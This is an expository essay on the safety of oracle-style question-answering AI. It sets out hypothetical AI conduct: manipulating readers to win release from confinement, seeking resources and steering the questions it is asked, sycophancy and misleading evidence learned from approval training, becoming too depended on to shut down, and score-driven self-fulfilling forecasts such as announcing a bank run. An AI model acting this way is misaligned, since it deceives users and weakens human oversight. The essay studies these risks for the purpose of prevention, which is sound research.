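# Question-answering AI systems that stay safe at any level of capability

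## What would it mean for a question-answering system to be safe at any level of capability?

A question-answering system is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers, which people read before deciding what to do. The older literature calls such a system an oracle, a name that pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, in *Oracle AI*, credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the danger of a very capable AI lies in what it might do, it seems prudent to build one that only answers questions. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 over whether this would work, and whether it would keep working as the system became far more capable than its users.

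### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AI systems into four "castes", which Katja Grace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 15*, part of an online reading group on the book. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals, such as a route planner that scores possible routes and displays the best.

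Suppose a city's pipes leak too much water. Its engineers could ask an oracle which mains to replace, order a genie to replace them, or put a sovereign in charge of the whole network. A tool would give them a ranked list of pipes.

Grace reports that Bostrom thought each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ less in what they can ultimately achieve than in how people try to control them. For example, an oracle that supplies blueprints lets its owners build whatever a genie would have built. Grace proposes comparing the types on two scales: how far the system acts on its own preferences, and how much continuing say humans have in what it does. Humans keep a lot of say over an oracle, but the oracle might be either a tool with no preferences or a rational agent whose only available actions are answers. Arbital's *Oracle*, an encyclopedia entry, even classes oracles as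 a subtype of genie. Whether an oracle is a tool or an agent matters because an argument that a goalless calculator is safe doesn't show that an agent is safe when it can act only through text.

Systems also differ in the kind of answer they give. pedrochaves and colleagues relay a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser in which an advisor says what people ought to do, a question-answerer responds to a particular query, and a predictor takes in a body of data and returns probabilities for future data. Much of the mathematical work concerns predictors.

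### Where the idea came from

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained that people kept reinventing the idea of an AI that only answers questions, usually remarking that such a system would need no goals. He replied that finding a good answer among all possible responses itself takes powerful optimisation. The system has to choose what to investigate and how to reason, and it needs some goal to guide those choices.

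Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave the idea its first long academic treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They examined methods for controlling an oracle and cautiously concluded that one is probably safer than an AI free to act. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives what may be the best reason for building oracles. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, and they would never agree on which one was safe. But they could all agree that an oracle is safe if it stays confined and answers accurately, so its designer would have far less to specify.

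Yudkowsky had already objected to the idea that building an oracle avoids the work of defining the right thing. An oracle that can correctly answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" must already contain an account of the right thing. The objection has force against an oracle that answers any question, but less against one that only forecasts rainfall.

### The worst-case standard

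A design is safe at any capability if the argument for its safety does not weaken as the system becomes more capable. Such an argument cannot depend on the system being unable to deceive its users, persuade them or notice an opportunity.

Safety at any level of capability is a much stronger demand than the one a developer faces before releasing a particular model. A safety case for a present model is a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model poses an acceptable risk in a particular setting. The developer can legitimately argue that the model cannot carry out a dangerous plan because it failed at the dangerous task. But that argument doesn't carry over to a stronger model. *Risks and mitigation strategies* describes a check with the same limitation, in which developers leave something valuable where the system is forbidden to go and watch whether the system takes it.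 The paper rates this trap as important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise it.

Yudkowsky states the strictest form of this requirement in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. He asks designers to imagine that their system suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it selected. If the system would then do harm, he considers that a bug in the program today, however remote the scenario. He compares it to a fault that crashes rocket software when four planets align, which a competent engineer would fix even if the next alignment were a century away. He still sees a role for physical barriers and monitoring as a second line of defence.

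*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents a formal model of the worst case. The oracle chooses one output from a set $\{o_1, o_2, \ldots, o_n, e\}$, where $o_1$ to $o_n$ are ordinary answers and $e$ is an answer that leads to the oracle's release through persuasion or trickery. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward picks $e$. The model assumes that the oracle will find $e$. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim that real systems will be like this. They use the worst case because nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily answers can manipulate people, and because a solution to the hardest case also covers the easier ones.

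The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this with the habits of cryptographers, who assume an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but if a method works even under that assumption, they don't have to worry about who is listening.

The same essay also explains where the standard goes wrong. Closing some loopholes achieves little against a misaligned AI that searches for a way past its overseers and can find the rest. But the training process that produced the AI is not an adversary trying to produce the most dangerous system possible, so the risk from training depends on how common dangerous systems are among those it might find. If half of them were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one, and showing that a catastrophic system was possible would not show that training would produce it. A simpler engineering objection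 is that if designers can say fairly precisely how much more capable one part of a system can be than another before the design fails, its failure at an infinite gap tells them little about the gap they will actually face.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that their predictor need not become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. They guarantee only that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse honest answers.

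Every safety argument rests on assumptions, so "safe at any capability" cannot mean safe unconditionally. It seems right to read the standard as ruling out any assumption that greater capability would itself make false. Armstrong and O'Rourke's main design, in which the oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, assumes that the automatic grader cannot be manipulated. This assumption is suspect because a more capable oracle might be able to manipulate the grader.

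### Truthful, honest and manipulative

"Tell the truth" combines several demands. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts. It is honest if it matches the system's beliefs (shorthand for the probabilities that its internal computations assign). It is manipulative if the system chooses it for its effect on people or events rather than for its accuracy.

Suppose a saver asks whether there is anything she should know about her bank. The system estimates that the bank has a one in five chance of failing within the year, but it replies that the bank has never failed to repay a depositor in ninety years. It chose this fact over many other true ones because it would keep her money in the bank. A fact-checker and a perfect lie detector would both pass the answer, since it is true and the system believes it.

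Honesty and accuracy can also occur without each other. If the bank had falsified its accounts, a system might honestly report a risk of one in a hundred and be badly wrong. A system might also misreport a mistaken estimate and happen to give the correct figure.

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" in a wider sense that also rules out manipulation. For them, an honest system is calibrated (of the events to which it gives a 20% probability, about 20% happen) and non-strategic, meaning that the starting assumptions, the type of model and the data determine its outputs, regardless of the effects an answer might have. They say such a system can still be mistaken. The narrower sense is more convenient for comparing designs, since some designs secure honesty in that sense without preventing manipulation, or the reverse.

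On this definition, whether an answer is manipulative depends on how the system selects it. A warning that the bank may fail could start a panic, but it would not be manipulative if the system issued it only because it was accurate. The saver's open question gave the system many possible answers to choose from. If she had asked for the probability that the bank fails within twelve months, the only honest reply would have been a single number. This lack of choice is a large part of the appeal of predictors.

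### Probabilities, scores and causes

The figure of one in five might come from updating a base rate on evidence about the bank. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 similar banks will fail within a year. This 2% rate is the prior, the probability before considering the evidence about this bank. Now suppose the bank has begun to borrow heavily overnight, as have 12 of the 20 banks that will fail and 49 of the 980 that won't. Of these 61 banks, 12 will fail, or about 20%. That is the posterior, the probability after updating on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write this update as $P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$, where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ examples, and they train a neural network to approximate the posterior.

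Training adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs do better on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward, a number assigned to what the model did. Training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, whether or not the designers intended it, so a safety argument depends heavily on the choice of measure.

For forecasts the natural measure is a proper scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke define it as a function $S(F,o)$, of an outcome $F$ and a report $o$, whose expected value is highest when $o$ equals the expectation of $F$. A common one is $-(F-o)^2$. Let $F$ be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and let $p$ be the probability of failure. The expected score for reporting $o$ is then

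$$-p(1-o)^2-(1-p)o^2 \;=\; -p(1-p)-(p-o)^2.$$

With $p = 0.2$, the honest report of 0.2 has an expected score of $-0.16$, compared with about $-0.18$ for a reassuring 0.05 and $-0.25$ for an alarming 0.5. The only term in the expected score that depends on the report $o$ is zero when $o = p$.

All this holds only if the report does not affect $p$. If publishing the forecast can change the bank's chances, the term $-p(1-p)$ also matters, and it is highest when the outcome is certain. A forecaster could then gain by making the outcome more predictable.

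A scoring rule also works only if people can eventually observe the outcome. They will know within a year whether the bank fails, but whether its assets cover its debts this afternoon is a latent variable, a fact they cannot observe directly and have to infer from evidence. Many of the questions people would most want a superhuman system to answer are about latent variables, including whether the system is deceiving them.

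Researchers often draw these situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and certain points are marked as decisions or rewards. In the bank example, the decision is the forecast and the reward is the score. One path runs directly from the forecast to the score, where only accuracy raises the score. A second runs from the forecast to the depositors who read it, then to their withdrawals, the bank's failure, and finally the score. Through this second path, a forecast can get a good score by making itself come true. Several designs for safe oracles in effect remove this path.

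### How today's assistants differ

Quillette (2024), in an article on Bostrom's book ten years on, classed ChatGPT as an oracle and the custom versions that OpenAI let users link to actions from November 2023 as genies. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a chat assistant waits for a question and replies in text, and a user can usually limit the reply's effect by disregarding it.

But assistants now commonly search the web, run code and operate other software, so their answers are no longer their only effect. Many also keep a memory between conversations. *Risks and mitigation strategies* recommends resetting an oracle after each run because this prevents some kinds of long-term plan from forming, and a persistent memory removes that protection.

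Chat assistants depart furthest from the ideal in their training. Developers first train a model to imitate human text and then, in most cases, adjust it towards answers that human evaluators prefer. As Bengio and colleagues note, this second stage rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluators. The path from answer to reward in the causal diagram therefore passes through a person's mind. The well-documented result is sycophancy, or telling users what they would like to hear. A proof about an idealised oracle thus does not apply to a chat assistant merely because both answer questions.

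### Three requirements

A proposed design has to be useful, and it has to be honest about latent variables as well as about forecasts that we can eventually check. It also must not steer the world, which means that neither its training nor its own reasoning may select answers based on the effects those answers would have.

Without the requirement that the system be useful, the problem is trivial. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle which its operators always switch off before anyone sees its answer would have no reason to manipulate them, but also no reason to give a useful answer. Arbital gives the less extreme example of a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the entry, people might be able to build such a system safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

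## How could a system that only answers questions do harm?

An oracle can do harm only through the people who read its answers. The five main arguments for how this could happen differ in what they assume about the system. Some assume that it has a goal, meaning that it chooses outputs for their predicted effects. Others would apply even to a system without goals. People often think oracles are safe because a question-answering system has no goals, but that answers only the first group of arguments.

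### Answers chosen for their effect on the reader

The most familiar argument is that the system steers events through the people who read its answers. It does this if what people read changes what they believe and do, and if something selects the system's answers for those changes. The system might select them itself in pursuit of a goal. Training might also select them, by reinforcing answers whose effects happened to earn a good score, in which case the system needs no goal.

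Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that a reward for correct answers is enough to create an incentive of this kind. Let $R_0$ be the highest expected reward a system can get by choosing its answers alone, and $R_X$ the highest it can get if it also controls some variable $X$. The system has an "intervention incentive" on $X$ whenever $R_X > R_0$. They prove that a causal influence diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows still leads from $X$ to the reward after one deletes the arrows that bring the system information it has no use for.

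In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, the state of the world passes this test. As in the bank example, the system's score depends on what happens in the world, so it would score higher if it could make the world match its answer.

The result describes what would improve the system's score, and how much it would improve depends on the question. A rainfall forecaster would also score better if it controlled the weather, but publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather. The incentive becomes dangerous only where answers have some influence over events, and much of that influence would have to come from persuasion.

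For a long time, the evidence on persuasion was anecdotal. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* relies on five games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played its gatekeeper, who would win $10 by refusing to release him. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of them. Five informal games between humans prove very little, but much larger experiments with real AI systems now exist.

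### What the persuasion experiments measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, who talked to one of 19 language models about political issues from a list of 707. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

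The most persuasive of the eight instructions given to the model was to supply facts and evidence. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

One of the techniques is close to an example of the argument above. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the reader's opinion. At every turn they generated at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This is manipulation as defined earlier, because the procedure picks replies for their effect, regardless of accuracy. With open-source models, the technique increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for falsehoods.

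Accuracy also fell in other conditions. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under the other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate, versus an average of 16% across all conditions.

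Lying may not make a system more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims and persuaded people no better. The falsehoods in persuasive answers may just be a by-product of making as many claims as possible. If so, restricting a system to true statements would not make it unpersuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the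 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

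Readers were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The persuasion also affected behaviour, at least when the stakes were small. In a separate study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But most of the influence wore off. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation had vanished after about four and a half months.

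These experiments support the premise that answers can persuade people. They don't show whether a system would try to persuade anyone unasked, because the researchers told it to. They also give only weak guidance about far more capable systems. In the 2025 data, each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion, and the relationship was not reliable among models that companies had refined by their own methods. This trend offers limited reassurance, because it comes from systems that argue more or less as people do, only faster, and a more capable system might discover a better method. Some theories of communication, however, hold that there are hard limits to how persuadable people are.

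The average shift among paid volunteers is also a poor measure of the risk in some of the worst cases. A system that would benefit from its own release might need to convince only one person, and it could wait for someone it was able to persuade.

### More computing power, more data and easier questions

Suppose an oracle's goal is to answer its questions correctly, now and in future. More computing power, more data or easier questions would help it do that. If an answer it could give today would bring it any of these, it has a reason to give that answer even when another would be more accurate. An apparently harmless goal therefore gives the system a reason to gather resources and influence what people ask. These aims are instrumental goals, meaning that they help achieve almost any other goal.

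City engineers might ask the system which water mains to replace. It might recommend covering the network with sensors and buying a larger computer to process the readings. It might also advise keeping the old mains whose leaks it already predicts well. An honest consultant could easily recommend the sensors too, so the engineers would struggle to tell from the advice alone whether it was meant to help the city or to make the system's own predictions more accurate.

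Unlike the argument from influence, this one requires the system to have a goal that extends beyond the present answer. Suppose the system will face 100 questions, earns a point for each correct answer and currently gets 80% right. Recommending the sensors lowers its expected score on today's question by half a point, because some other answer is more likely to be correct. But it also raises the system's accuracy on the remaining 99 questions to 90%, a gain of 9.9 points. If the system's goal is only to maximize today's score, it loses half a point by recommending the sensors and gains nothing.

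*Risks and mitigation strategies* suggests that designers could try to exploit this by using a high discount rate, which makes later rewards count for much less. If each question counts for a tenth as much as the one before it, the 9.9-point gain in the example shrinks to about 0.01 and the sensors are no longer worth recommending. Everitt and colleagues also note that designers can build question-answering systems that lack long-term goals.

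In their mathematics, a system has an "observation incentive" for a fact if seeing it before deciding would raise the best reward the system could get. Almost any oracle has such incentives, since more relevant data nearly always helps. But a fact can help with today's answer only if it arrives before that answer, so the system can't use today's answer to obtain it. An incentive to change something the system can't influence has no effect on its behavior, and they compare it to wishing that gravity were weaker. The incentive can affect the system's answers when one answer can change the data available for the next.

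### Must an answerer have goals?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case that a system that only answers questions need not do harm. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he argued that people worried about AI were neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In his sense, as in Bostrom's, a tool displays the best option it finds and has no further step that carries it out. Google Maps, for example, displays a route to the airport but does not make the user follow it.

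Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, extended the point to very capable systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a world of AI services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources. Together they could do whatever people hoped a single superintelligence would do, including developing new services, though none would be an agent with long-range plans.

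Yudkowsky seems right that something has to guide the search for a good answer, but the resource argument needs more than that. A chess program searches hard for a winning line, and its search gives no weight to whether there is a next game. Likewise, a system could direct its reasoning very effectively towards the present question and have no preferences about anything after it.

Even a system with a limited task can take risky actions while working on it, though. A route planner finishes in a second without acting on anything outside itself, but a research assistant that spends several hours on one question, searching the web and running code, has many opportunities to obtain more computing power before it answers. Those resources could be useful to it even if its goal ends with the question. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for a system that receives fixed data, does a fixed amount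 of computation and returns one output.

What a trained system aims at can also differ from what its developer rewards. Scoring answers one at a time means that training doesn't reward long-range plans, but it may not reliably produce a system without them. Anyone trying to train a goalless predictor has to determine whether it does.

I don't think Karnofsky and Drexler need to win this argument outright to have shown something useful.

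Ruling out a goal removes a reason for a system to gather resources. But a pure tool of the kind Karnofsky describes still gives people a plan, and the plan itself can be dangerous.

### Designs that nobody can inspect

People will ask a very capable oracle for things they cannot invent themselves, such as drugs, materials and software. In some cases they will be unable to tell whether a design does anything besides what they asked for. If the benefits are large enough, they will build it anyway, along with anything hidden in it. *Risks and mitigation strategies* describes the worst case as a technology with undetectable "poison pills".

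A system would need something to gain to set a deliberate trap, but it could cause harm by accident without having any aim. Suppose engineers ask for a pipe coating that prevents leaks for fifty years, and the system searches millions of compounds and scores them only on leakage. A coating that slowly releases a toxin could rank first because the scoring ignores toxicity, and it would still be a correct answer to the engineers' question.

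People can test designs before they use them. The same paper proposes a sensible version of this for questions that humans could solve given enough time. The operators let the system answer, then exhaustively check a random sample of the answers. The system cannot behave well only on the test questions, because they are chosen after it has answered.

If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all turn out to be sound, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers are bad. That error rate would be excellent for a weather service, but if one design in 100,000 were catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one. The method also provides no direct evidence about answers to questions that people could never solve, which are the ones they would most want to ask.

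This argument should worry us more in subjects where answers are harder to check. A mathematician can often check a proof she could not have found, but a doctor may need decades to learn a new drug's long-term effects.

### Training on approval

Training a system on human ratings strengthens whatever earns high ratings. People sometimes give high ratings to answers that are pleasing or convincing but wrong, so training will push the system towards pleasing and convincing people, at least where that is easier than being right. This can happen even if the system has no goal.

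A little algebra shows when the problem is worst. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $h$ the chance that an evaluator approves a correct answer and $f$ the chance that she approves a wrong one. The overall approval rate is

$$A = c\,h + (1-c)\,f.$$

Training can raise the approval rate $A$ by raising $c$, the share of answers that are correct, which is what the developers want, or by raising $f$, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the evaluator approves 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If the system makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that she approves 70% of them, overall approval rises to 75%. To reach 75% only by giving more correct answers, the system would have to go from 50% correct to 87.5%.

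As questions get harder for the evaluator, $h$ and $f$ move closer together. When she can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, they are equal, $c$ drops out of the formula, and the ratings contain no information about correctness. Greater capability makes this worse if it leads the system to answer questions its evaluators cannot judge, so a safety argument based on approval fails the worst-case standard.

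Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) seemed to observe this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training on ratings, to small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. With a reward based on general chat preferences, approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Evaluators approved 46.7% of wrong answers before the training and 70.2% afterwards. Wen and colleagues described models that cherry-picked or invented evidence for their answers.

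Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code behind this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute the general point that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead, but the 2024 experiment is now weak evidence for it.

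Other work also supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and reported that the share of responses with a perfect rating rose to more than 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. On a test of political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 10% and paltering by about 4%. Paltering means misleading people with true statements, as in the reply to the saver that her bank had never failed to repay a depositor. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which preference data biases the learned reward and, through it, the model's behaviour.

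### Do people really prefer to hear what they want to hear?

The approval argument depends on human ratings being biased in this way, and experiments on sycophancy mostly suggest that they are. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

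In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not automatically take their side. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be training it to be more sycophantic.

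*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) complicates this a little. Naveed and Fain gave one model four personas and tested how well each stuck to the truth when a user repeatedly challenged it. The persona told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the model with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic persona 8.7%. Around 400 people then used the personas to discuss policy or improve their emails. They found the accurate persona less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly above the ordinary model. Going by these results, a developer would lose users' approval by making the model put accuracy first, but gain no detectable approval by making it more flattering, perhaps because the ordinary model was already fairly flattering.

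Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. This fits the idea that sycophancy mainly makes people surer of what they already think, which would not show up as a change of mind. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a system can make people surer without saying anything false. A sycophantic system selects examples that fit the user's hypothesis $h^*$, so it draws data from $p(d \mid h^*)$ when it should draw from $p(d \mid \text{true process})$.

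Someone trying to guess the rule behind some number sequences might settle on a rule that allows only half the sequences the true rule allows. Any example that fits her guess is twice as likely if the guess is right. If she sees only examples that fit but takes them to be a fair sample, each one doubles her odds that the guess is right. Ten examples multiply those odds by 1,024, even though the guess is wrong. In the paper's experiment, selecting examples this way made people more confident and less likely to discover the true rule.

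Warning people about sycophancy helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who suspects that the chatbot is sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation goes on. These users became confident in a falsehood much less often than unsuspecting users, but some still did. When the chatbot was blatantly sycophantic, users soon noticed and discounted its answers.

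This evidence comes from current assistants, whose flattery researchers know how to recognise and measure. A far more capable system trained on approval might win people over in ways that nobody would think to count as flattery, and experiments like these would not detect them.

### Dependence

Finally, an oracle could do harm because people depend on it, even if it has no goal and its answers are good at first. A reliable oracle is useful, so people build their work around it and stop maintaining the alternatives, which makes it harder and harder to switch off. If its answers later turn out to be harmful, its owners may be unable to do without them. *Risks and mitigation strategies* describes a system so important to the economy or society that people dare not turn it off, whatever it does.

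A system with goals could encourage this deliberately, for example by giving advice that leaves people needing more advice, but convenience alone would be enough to cause it.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found early signs of something similar in personal life. The study assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to their friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral version. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time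 with other people.

These effects are small, and reluctance to bother a friend is very different from a water network that nobody can run without the system. The city could guard against that by keeping engineers who can run the network unaided. It would have to keep paying them and letting them practise long after the oracle had become better at the work than they were.

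## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

The more that people depend on an oracle, the more its forecasts affect what they do, and therefore the events it forecasts. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of high inflation changes what people buy. When publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event, researchers call it performative prediction.

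Suppose an event happens with probability $f(p)$ when an oracle publishes the forecast $p$. The forecast is accurate only if $f(p) = p$, in which case it is called self-consistent, or a fixed point of $f$. If $f$ has no sudden jumps, at least one self-consistent forecast exists. If any change in the forecast also produces a smaller change in the true probability, there is exactly one.

When a forecast affects its own outcome, there may be no accurate forecast to give. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast of 80% then guarantees no outbreak and a forecast of 20% guarantees one, so every forecast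 is wrong.

When a prediction affects the outcome, there may also be several accurate answers. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine an oracle that investors trust so much that they buy when it predicts rising prices and sell when it predicts falling ones. Either prediction would come true, so something other than an instruction to be accurate will determine which one the oracle gives.

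### A bank run that scores well

If the oracle chooses its forecasts to maximise a score, the score determines which forecast it gives. Suppose a bank, shakier than the one in the earlier examples, has a 40% chance of a run if its depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they panic. They panic whenever the oracle puts the chance of a run at 70% or more. The only self-consistent forecasts are 40% and 95%.

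With the quadratic score, the expected score for publishing $p$ is

$$-f(p)\,(1-f(p)) \;-\; (p-f(p))^2.$$

The second term is zero for a self-consistent forecast, which leaves $-p(1-p)$. This is $-0.24$ for the 40% forecast and $-0.0475$ for the 95% forecast, and no other forecast scores higher than the 95% one. An oracle that maximises its expected score will therefore announce the run.

Checking the oracle's record would not expose the problem. If it made this forecast for 100 such banks, about 95 would suffer runs, as it had predicted, but only about 40 would have if it had given the other accurate answer. The forecast is honest, since the oracle does expect a run, but it is manipulative in the sense used earlier, because the oracle chose it for its effect on depositors.

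The quadratic score favours certainty, even when certainty is bad for people. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a different bank-run example, in which the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected score, though the first leaves the bank fairly safe and the second nearly destroys it.

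Which self-consistent forecasts score better depends on the scoring rule. In *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, Treutlein and Hudson consider strictly proper rules, for which the true probability is the only best report when forecasts don't influence the outcome. They prove that under any such rule, for any self-consistent forecast between 0 and 1, either all higher self-consistent forecasts or all lower ones would score better.

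Designers can choose which outcome the oracle's forecasts push toward. Suppose they add one point to the quadratic score whenever there is no run. This doesn't change the best report when the forecast has no influence, but in the first bank example the 40% forecast now has an expected score of 0.36 and the 95% forecast only 0.0025. The oracle would give the 40% forecast, which keeps depositors calm. But to set the bonus, the designers have to say which outcome they prefer, and an oracle was supposed to make that unnecessary.

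### When only one forecast is self-consistent

An oracle may be unsafe even when the only self-consistent forecast is harmless, because it may not report that forecast.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of whether a new restaurant will survive its first year. A favourable forecast brings in customers, so that $f(p) = 0.5 + 0.2p$. The only self-consistent forecast is $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. Putting this $f$ into the expected score gives

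$$-0.5 + 0.8p - 0.6p^2,$$

which is highest when $p$ is two-thirds. The best-scoring report is therefore about 66.7%, and the restaurant's true chance of survival is then about 63.3%. The exaggeration costs the oracle about 0.0011 in accuracy, but it gains about 0.0022 because the outcome has become slightly more predictable.

For the quadratic score, the best report satisfies $p - f(p) = f'(p)\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ whenever it lies strictly between 0 and 1. The exaggeration, $p - f(p)$, is the forecast's influence, $f'(p)$, times the forecast's distance from 50%. Here that is 0.2 times 16.7 percentage points, or 3.3 percentage points.

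Treutlein and Hudson explain this by comparing the oracle to a trader. A trader who has bought many contracts that pay $1 if the restaurant survives has a stake in its survival. If a higher market price would attract customers, she may buy a few more contracts at a loss to make the ones she already owns more valuable. The price then ends up above her own estimate of the restaurant's chance of surviving.

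The bank oracle manipulated people, but its forecast was consistent with its own calculations. Rewarding accuracy has also failed to make the restaurant oracle honest, because it reports a figure that it has calculated to be wrong.

### How much a better scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether designers could prevent this with a different scoring rule. They assumed an expert that knows $f$ and reports whatever maximises its expected score. The designers don't know $f$, but they may know a limit on how strongly $f$ responds to the forecast.

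Every strictly proper rule has cases like the restaurant, and they are not rare. If $f$ is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the chance that the best-scoring report is self-consistent is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

For yes-or-no questions, designers can still make the error as small as they like, as long as they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But the scoring rules that achieve this penalize misreports very unevenly. Suppose the true probability can move as much as the forecast does, and the designers will tolerate an error of 0.01 on the paper's measure of distance. Under the rule the paper uses, the penalty for the same small misreport is then about 130,000 times as large near a forecast of two-thirds as near one-half. An AI trained on such a rule might learn very little about forecasting events whose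 chances are about even. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule that works, this unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

With three or more possible outcomes, even this is impossible. Some error remains whichever proper scoring rule the designers choose, and when the forecast's influence is small, that error is at least proportional to the influence.

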